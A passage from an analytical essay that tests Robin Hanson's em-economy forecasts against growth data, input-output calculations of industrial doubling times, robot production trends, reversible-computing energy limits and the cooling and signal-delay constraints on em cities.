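Hanson's industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is doubtful too, because the world economy has never grown that fast. On his preferred curve, the present is the middle of a long transition, and industry's contribution overtakes the older economy's in 2020. Output should then be growing at the average of the two modes' rates, about 5.5% a year. Growth should have been speeding up in the years before that, but world output only doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.6% a year, according to a study of long-run growth published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

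### The forecast for 2025

Hanson also used the history to predict when the economy would speed up. His 2001 model paper reports a median prediction, from his 1998 work, that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. World growth in 2025 and 2026 has been far below the roughly 41% a year needed to double in two years.

A median forecast leaves half the probability for later dates, so one missed date is weak evidence against the whole approach. But Hanson's dates have varied a lot. In a 1998 message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he wrote that the change might come within about fifty years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner* (1998), he reasoned from the supply of investment and suggested about a century and a half. In his 2015 article he gave the date as sometime in the next century, and in a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, as the next few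 centuries.

Hanson had a reason to trust his preferred model's speed of growth more than its date. When he refitted it using only data up to 1900, the industrial doubling time was 6.4 years, close to the 6.3 years from the full data, but the date when industry takes over moved from 2020 to about 2060. The refitted model also predicted that output would grow 22-fold during the twentieth century, when it actually grew 37-fold. The test shows that the estimated doubling time is stable when the data change, but the estimate could still be wrong, and the slow growth since 2000 suggests that it is.

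### How long factories take to copy themselves

The book's other evidence for a doubling time of a few weeks comes from manufacturing. In the passage *Book Review* quotes, Hanson looks at how long machine shops and factories today take to make a mass of machines similar in quality, quantity, variety and value to the machines they use. If a shop could do this in a month, and ems supplied the labour, the stock of machines might double every month.

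The time a machine shop takes to produce its own worth of equipment is the right thing to measure, but it covers only one part of the economy. A machine shop buys its steel, electricity, motors and computer chips from other firms. For the economy to double, the steel mills, power stations and chip factories must double too, and some of them take much longer than a machine shop to produce their own worth of equipment.

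Caplan thought the evidence far too weak. In a summary at Econlib, he wrote that the world economy will never double in a year, much less a month, whatever happens with AI. In his longer review, he pointed to hundreds of possible bottlenecks, including regulation, natural resources and good locations, and argued that even zoning could be enough to prevent such fast growth. He gave monthly doubling a near-zero chance before looking at the arguments and found nothing in the book to change his mind.

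Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry. People eventually overcame the obstacles that delayed those eras. He also asked whether every government would keep its obstacles if removing them might quickly let a city or nation dominate the world.

Competition between countries is a good answer to the point about zoning. If a country with 1% of world output allowed unrestricted growth and doubled its output every year while everyone else stood still, it would produce more than the rest of the world combined in less than seven years. But competition can't make a steel mill reproduce faster than its equipment allows. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examines nine objections to very fast growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concludes that such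 growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence isn't warranted.

### Counting every industry

Better evidence has appeared since Caplan wrote. In a simple example, an economy makes only one kind of machine, worth $1 million. Each machine produces $700,000 of new machines a year, after replacing worn parts. If the owners reinvest everything continuously, the stock grows at a rate of 70% a year and doubles in about a year (0.69 / 0.7).

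Real economies have many industries, and input-output tables record how much each buys from the others. Calculations published in 2026 use the 2017 tables for the United States, which cover 398 industries, together with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. In these calculations, computing power replaces every worker, with a $30,000 robot body added where the job is physical. The result is the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together.

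With current production methods, the economy doubles in about 1.2 years if plants run at the highest level they could sustain in an emergency, or in nine months if they run every hour of the week. These figures allow for poorer ores and construction delays, and assume that owners reinvest everything. With more ordinary saving, the doubling times are about 2.2 and 1.2 years, respectively. If robots and computing were ten times as expensive, the economy would still double in just over two years, even at today's working hours.

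The first doubling would be slower because the United States makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal for rapid growth. Energy production would take roughly four years to double while industry reorganised. The second doubling would take about half as long.

Production methods would also change once labour was cheap. Firms could do without offices and payroll departments. They could build lighter machines that wear out sooner, since a machine built to last thirty years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. Some old methods would become attractive again, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which needs many more workers than a modern one but less equipment per ton of steel. Ems or robots could supply the workers. Changes like these reduce the doubling time to between four and eight months, using only methods industry has already tried.

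Energy is the tightest limit. If the economy ran on electricity from today's solar panels, the power industry would need about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace its own equipment, and the whole economy could double no faster than about every 17 months. Fossil fuels would allow faster growth but would run down reserves and produce enormous emissions.

Thinner solar panels could ease this limit. Most of the material in a modern panel is there to help it survive decades outdoors. Thin panels that last only a year could generate the energy used to make them in about ten days, even with storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. Allowing for supply delays and the factories that build the panels, energy production could double every ten days to a month. This would require solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale, and it shows only that energy need not prevent the economy from doubling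 in weeks. Robots and computer chips have longer supply chains, which are harder to estimate from physics.

Chips matter especially for ems because copying a brain's internal processes could take far more computing than the calculations assume. Their figure is about 10^15 operations a second, a rough estimate of what software would need to do the same work as a human brain. If an em needed a thousand times as much computing, much more of the economy's investment would have to go into hardware, and growth could slow considerably.

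These calculations provide the evidence Caplan demanded on annual doubling, at least as far as physical bottlenecks go. They don't predict that governments would permit such growth or that owners would reinvest enough to achieve it. With methods that industry already knows, they give doubling times of months rather than weeks.

### From a year to a few weeks

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note, arrives at a similar starting point using simpler methods. US manufacturing produces about $1 of value a year for every $2 of physical capital, which suggests that factories could duplicate themselves in two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

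The note's other estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. It works day and night at twice the pace of an average labourer, so it produces about $240,000 of work a year and pays for itself in five months. But that price assumes the maker can use existing factories. Having to build new ones quickly raises the doubling time to one to two years, and cheaper AI labour brings it back to about one year. Forethought stresses that these figures are rough, and one passage in its appendix gives "a few years" instead.

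Actual robot production is a poor guide to how fast an em economy would double. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that makers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months. They built about 570,000 robotic arms, a much more established product, but that output doubled only every eight years. Humanoid production can grow this quickly because it is tiny and draws on the rest of industry for parts.

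Forethought expects growth to accelerate as manufacturers learn. From past experience in other industries, it estimates that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. If it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, then the next three would take six months each, the three after that three months each, and the following three six weeks each. After less than six years there would be 4,096 times as many robots, and the number would be doubling about every three weeks. But a single type of equipment that improved slowly could prevent this acceleration if nothing could replace it.

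Forethought thinks doubling times of days or weeks are possible in the long run with nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that can build a wide range of structures. As evidence, it cites fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks. Animals show that complex things can reproduce this fast, but they don't make steel or computer chips, and nobody has built a machine that reproduces as they do.

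A doubling time of a few weeks is therefore more plausible later in an em economy than at its start. This is a problem for Hanson's timetable, because he expects the whole em era to last only a year or two. If the economy took a year to double at first, the era would end after one or two doublings, before manufacturers had learned enough to cut the doubling time to weeks.

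## Engineering estimates: hardware, speed, cooling and cities

Em hardware sets the floor under wages and determines how fast ems think and how close together they live. Hanson's analysis of speed and density relies more on engineering estimates than on economics.

### The price of speed

The neurons in a brain all work at once, and each is slow. A computer can use fewer processors than the brain has neurons, because each processor can update many neurons in turn. Suppose one processor for every thousand neurons is just enough to run an em at human speed. Giving each neuron its own processor then makes the em run 1,000 times as fast on 1,000 times the hardware. The $2.00 em of the earlier example becomes a kilo-em that costs $2,000 per calendar hour. But it thinks for 1,000 hours in that time, so an hour of its experience still costs $2.00.

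Hanson expects the cost of running an em to stay roughly proportional to its speed, from a millionth of human speed up to at least a million times human speed. He explains the upper figure in the chapter *Scales*. Neurons take at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits switch about ten billion times faster. An em using these circuits would run a million times as fast as a human, assuming that a program needs 10,000 circuit steps to work out whether a neuron fires and that energy and cooling are cheap enough for ems to use the fastest circuits.

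One kilo-em does about as much work as a thousand ems at human speed, so employers need a reason to prefer the faster em. The main reason Hanson gives is coordination. A fast manager can supervise more workers, and one very fast programmer can write a system that would otherwise need a team. Some physical jobs also need speed. Hanson matches a kilo-em with a robot body about a millimetre tall, whose limbs would move too quickly for a slow mind to control.

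Ems also want to finish a career before their job changes. At 1,000 times human speed, a 50-year career takes 18 days, less than one doubling time if the economy doubles monthly. In another chapter, *Variations*, Hanson puts the typical speed within a factor of four of 1,000. If the economy took a year to double, as it might at first, an em running at only 50 times human speed could finish the same career in one doubling time.

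Ems who work together need similar speeds to hold a conversation, so Hanson expects speeds to clump, with each common speed about eight times the one below it. A meeting that lasts an hour for kilo-ems, which run at a thousand times human speed, takes 3.6 seconds by the clock. In that time, an em at 125 times human speed would experience seven and a half minutes. That em could move to faster hardware for the meeting, but this would cost more. The need to talk is a good reason to expect clumps, though the ratio of eight is more speculative.

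The clumps would also be social classes. Fast ems would hold most senior jobs, could out-think slower ems in a negotiation, and would get rich sooner. With wages 20 cents above subsistence, a kilo-em can save $200 per calendar hour, while an em at human speed can save 20 cents. Hanson thinks one vote per em would work badly and considers weighting votes by speed, which would give a kilo-em 1,000 times the vote of an em at human speed.

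### Slow retirement

Ems that run more slowly cost proportionally less to run. Alexander's *Book Review* gives the example of an em that costs $100 a year to run at full speed and has saved only $10, enough for about five weeks. At one-thousandth of full speed, it costs 10 cents a year. Its $10 earns that much if invested at 1%, so the em can retire indefinitely.

Slow retirement is risky because the rest of the world doesn't slow down. The retiree experiences about nine hours per calendar year. If a war destroys the data centre two days after the em retires, the em has had less than three minutes of retirement. Even a 1% yearly risk of destruction leaves an average of 100 calendar years, which the em experiences as about five weeks. It would have done just as well to spend its savings on running at full speed. Higher returns would help, and an economy that grew as fast as Hanson expects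 should offer them. At a return of 100% a year, the same $10 would pay for a tenth of full speed.

*Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains why ems also have a slowest useful speed. A slower em needs fewer processors but just as much memory, so once memory is most of the cost, slowing down further saves little. Hanson's middle estimate for this speed is a ten-billionth of human speed, at which a thousand calendar years would feel like three seconds. His range runs from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth.

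### Why energy and cooling take half the budget

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, as Scientific American's *‘Momentum Computing’ Pushes Technology’s Thermodynamic Limits* explains. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Ordinary logic gates erase information. An AND gate turns two input bits into one output bit, and if the output is 0, three different pairs of inputs could have produced it. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs, so a computer built from such gates can later run its steps backwards to clear its memory without erasing anything.

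Reversible circuits save the most energy when they run slowly. Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, give the rule for a circuit that raises its voltage gradually instead of all at once. Ideally, it loses a fraction 2RC/T of the energy an ordinary circuit loses, where T is the time the voltage takes to rise and RC (resistance times capacitance) is the circuit's natural charging time. If T is 100 times RC, the circuit loses 2% of what an ordinary one does, and doubling T halves that loss.

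Hanson works out what this means for costs in *A Future Of Pipes*, a post on Overcoming Bias. Suppose N processors run at speed s, so that together they perform Ns operations a second. Each processor costs p to rent. The energy lost per operation rises in proportion to s, and a faster processor also performs more operations, so the cost of its energy and cooling rises with s². If q is that cost at a speed of 1, the total is

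C = pN + qNs²

Dividing by Ns gives the cost per operation:

C / (Ns) = p/s + qs

For a given amount of computing, running processors faster lowers the hardware cost, p/s, but raises the cost of energy and cooling, qs. The total is lowest when its derivative, −p/s² + q, is zero, which gives a speed of s = √(p/q). Both terms then equal √(pq), so hardware accounts for half the cost, and energy and cooling for the other half. If p and q are both $1.00, the best speed is 1 and the total cost is $2.00. At half or twice that speed, the total is $2.50.

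In this formula, s is the speed of a processor. An em that wants to think faster rents more processors and runs each at the same s, so the em's cost rises in proportion to its thinking speed. This stops working when engineers can't divide the em's work among any more processors. If the cheapest processors took 100 million steps a second, a 10,000-step neuron program would take 0.1 milliseconds, and an em could run at most 200 times as fast as a human. Kilo-ems would then need faster processors and would cost more per subjective hour than slower ems.

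The formula also means that if only hardware gets cheaper, the cost per operation falls by less than the hardware price. The lowest cost per operation is 2√(pq), so if p falls to a hundredth and q stays the same, the cost falls only to a tenth. This matters for Hanson's 2001 growth model, in which most of the extra growth came from falling computer prices. If those prices halved every four years instead of every two, the doubling time after machines took over would be nearly three years instead of 18 months.

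### How close reversible computing is

Hanson expected the energy used per gate operation to fall to the minimum needed to erase a bit by about 2035. After that, only reversible designs could reduce it further. Conventional chips seem unlikely to reach that limit by then. In 2022, Scientific American estimated that they used a few thousand times the minimum energy and doubted that silicon could get below about 100 times. Starting from 3,000 times the minimum in 2022, energy per operation would have to halve every 13 or 14 months to reach the limit by 2035.

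Reversible designs could become worthwhile before then, because they also recover some of the much larger amount of energy that ordinary chips lose when they switch. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports renewed interest in them as progress in conventional chips slows. In August 2025, the London company Vaire Computing tested a chip called Ice River, which used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Vaire's chief technology officer told eeNews Europe that the company had deliberately kept the logic on its first chip simple, with shift registers and adders. Vaire, which has a commercial interest in the technology, says it has a "deep belief" that all computation will be reversible in 15 years.

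More complicated circuits save less energy. In simulations at 100 megahertz, Łukowski and colleagues found that their simplest gate used about a fifth of the energy of its conventional equivalent, while a circuit that compares two four-bit numbers used about half at best. The comparison assumes that conventional gates switch on every cycle, but many switch less often in practice, which would reduce the advantage. Some losses remain however slowly the circuit runs, and at low speeds more current leaks away during each cycle. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a tool for designing reversible circuits, identifies further overheads from extra wiring and the steps needed to undo intermediate results.

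These losses change Hanson's result that half the budget goes to hardware and half to energy and cooling. If each operation also loses a fixed amount of energy worth r, its cost is p/s + qs + r. The best speed stays the same, but energy and cooling now take more than half the budget, or two thirds if p, q and r are all $1.00.

Scaling up is another problem. DeBenedictis (2026) reports in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* that research programmes have made about a dozen test chips of this kind, none of which led to a commercially viable design. He blames the inductors, which store energy between operations but lose too much of it. He proposes superconducting ones, and thinks a single layer would be enough for a small chip that controls a quantum computer, though a high-end AI chip would need hundreds.

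Superconductors also need refrigeration. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, describes a superconducting memory bit that uses an estimated five times the minimum energy, but at -269°C. The minimum is lower at lower temperatures, but even an ideal refrigerator would use as much energy as this saves, and real refrigerators use much more.

If reversible hardware stays expensive, ems would still earn little more than they cost to run, but they might cost too much to compete with humans. Today's best AI chips perform roughly a trillion operations per joule. At that efficiency, an em needing 10^15 operations a second would draw a kilowatt, which costs 10 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If it needed a thousand times as much computing, electricity alone would cost $100 an hour. Cutting the energy use of conventional chips from 3,000 times the physical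 limit to 100 times would lower that to about $3.30. Cheap ems may therefore be possible without reversible computing, but there would be no reason to expect the half-and-half budget, because running ordinary chips more slowly doesn't save energy in the same way.

### Cooling a city

Almost all the electricity an em uses ends up as heat. In his 1994 article, Hanson imagined ems with bodies 7 millimetres tall that ran about 260 times as fast as humans and used 16 watts each. He wrote that billions of them could live in one high-rise if it had enough power and cooling. One billion would use 16 gigawatts, about the output of sixteen large nuclear reactors.

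A city ten times as wide, deep and tall has 1,000 times the volume to cool but only 100 times the surface through which fluid can enter and leave. Hanson proposes cooling large cities with a branching network of pipes, like blood vessels, that carries cool fluid close to every point and hot fluid away. With a suitable design, the share of the city's volume given to pipes grows only with the logarithm of that volume. If pipes took up 50% of a city and each doubling of volume added one percentage point, a city 1,000 times as large would need about 60%. Hanson argues that the economic advantages of size grow faster than the pipes' share, so cooling wouldn't limit how large cities could get.

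Hanson suggests cooling em cities by pumping in a slurry of ice and water and taking out water that is nearly boiling. Melting ice absorbs as much heat as warming the same mass of water by 80°C. A kilogram of slurry that is one quarter ice can absorb about 500 kilojoules on its way to boiling, twelve times as much as a kilogram of water that warms by 10°C, so the pipes can be much smaller. However, making the ice takes power and releases heat outside the city, and the em hardware has to work at close to 100°C.

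Hanson expects pipes to fill roughly half the city, based on a budget that puts half of spending into energy and cooling. The estimate for pipes is less certain than the budget, because that half covers energy as well as cooling, and because equal spending doesn't necessarily mean equal volume. If a cubic metre of computers cost ten times as much as a cubic metre of pipes, equal spending on the two would fill about 90% of the space with pipes.

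Hanson acknowledges that the argument also assumes a large reservoir of cool fluid nearby. The high-rise with a billion ems would need about 32 cubic metres of slurry a second. A city of a trillion such ems, the size of community Hanson expects, would need 32,000, or roughly twice the flow of the Mississippi. Ten more doublings, which would take ten months at one doubling a month, would raise the requirement to more than twenty times the flow of all the world's rivers, and the heat released would equal about a tenth of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. More efficient hardware would reduce these figures, but a fast-growing em economy would still need the sea for cooling, and even the sea might not be enough for long.

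### How far apart ems can live

People today gain from living near one another but lose time travelling. Hanson cites estimates that doubling a city's population raises output per person by about 10% and the cost of traffic congestion per person by 34%. Ems could meet in virtual reality while their hardware stayed where it was, so they would keep the gain and avoid most of the congestion. He therefore expects most ems to live in a few enormous cities. He predicts a city of a trillion ems by extending a historical pattern in which the population of a typical community was about the square of that in the previous era, from bands of about 30 to villages of 1,000 and cities of a million. Three earlier sizes are very little evidence for that prediction.

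Signal delay keeps ems close together. A human reacts in about a tenth of a second, so a kilo-em reacts in about 0.1 milliseconds. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, enough for a round trip to someone 15 kilometres away. The table applies the same calculation to other speeds, with costs based on the $2.00 example.

| Speed relative to a human | Cost per calendar hour | Calendar time for an 8-hour workday | Greatest distance for natural conversation |
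|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | 8 hours | 15,000 km |
| 125 | $250 | 3.8 minutes | 120 km |
| 1,000 | $2,000 | 29 seconds | 15 km |
| 8,000 | $16,000 | 3.6 seconds | 1.9 km |
| 1,000,000 | $2 million | 0.03 seconds | 15 metres |

These distances are upper limits. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds the speed of light, which reduces a kilo-em's range to 10 kilometres before counting any delay from switching equipment.

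Moving goods would be even slower. A truck that takes 15 minutes to cross a city would keep a kilo-em waiting for more than ten subjective days, so Hanson expects ems to make most things close to where they use them. He also thinks they would have little interest in space travel, since a three-day trip to the Moon would last about eight subjective years for a kilo-em.

### Inside an em city

Ems who need to talk to many others would pay the most for central locations. Buildings there would extend upwards and downwards, and hold computers that do more work per cubic metre, even if they cost more per operation. In *Infrastructure*, the chapter on how em cities would work, Hanson says lighter hardware would go higher up because it needs less structural support. Fast ems would mostly live near the centre and slower ones further out, perhaps in separate districts for each common speed. The very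 fastest might live at the edge, where cooling would presumably be easier. Builders would assemble modular structures quickly and replace them often, because the economy would soon outgrow them.

Space in such a city is useful only with power, cooling and fast connections, so Hanson proposes combinatorial auctions, in which people bid on packages. Suppose a firm would pay $100 for two neighbouring blocks but only $20 for either one alone. A second bidder offers $45 for the first block, and a third offers $30 for the second. In separate auctions, the firm might pay a lot for one block and lose the other. In a combinatorial auction, the firm wins both because its $100 bid exceeds the other bids' $75 total. Hanson thinks such auctions could replace much of today's zoning and utility planning. They would be hard to run across a whole city, because even 30 blocks can form more than a billion packages,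 and moving a main cooling pipe after each auction would be expensive.

Humans would be kept out of most of the city for their safety. *Infrastructure* warns that the temperatures, pressures, vibrations and chemicals there could harm them, and its transport wouldn't suit human bodies. Much of this depends on design choices. A city that used more water and released it at 40°C could keep more of its space safe for people, but the larger pipes and human-sized corridors would take valuable room.

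### If work can tolerate delay

The case for one dense city is weaker if ems can do most of their work without constant conversation, and Hanson's forecast about spurs suggests that many could. A kilo-em spur finishes a one-hour task in 3.6 seconds. Sending the result to the far side of the world through optical fibre takes about a tenth of a second, which feels like 100 seconds to a kilo-em. This delay is too long for a conversation but hardly matters for a finished report. Hanson expects spurs to interact a lot with one another, but a team of spurs could share one building and send only its results elsewhere.

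Employers could also choose slower ems. An hour of thinking costs the same at 100 times human speed as at 1,000 times, and the slower em can talk naturally with colleagues 150 kilometres away. In *Variations*, Hanson expects typical speeds to decline as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them. If most jobs could tolerate lower speeds or longer delays, companies would put em hardware wherever electricity and cold water were cheapest. Ems might then live in many settlements along cold coasts instead of a few giant cities.
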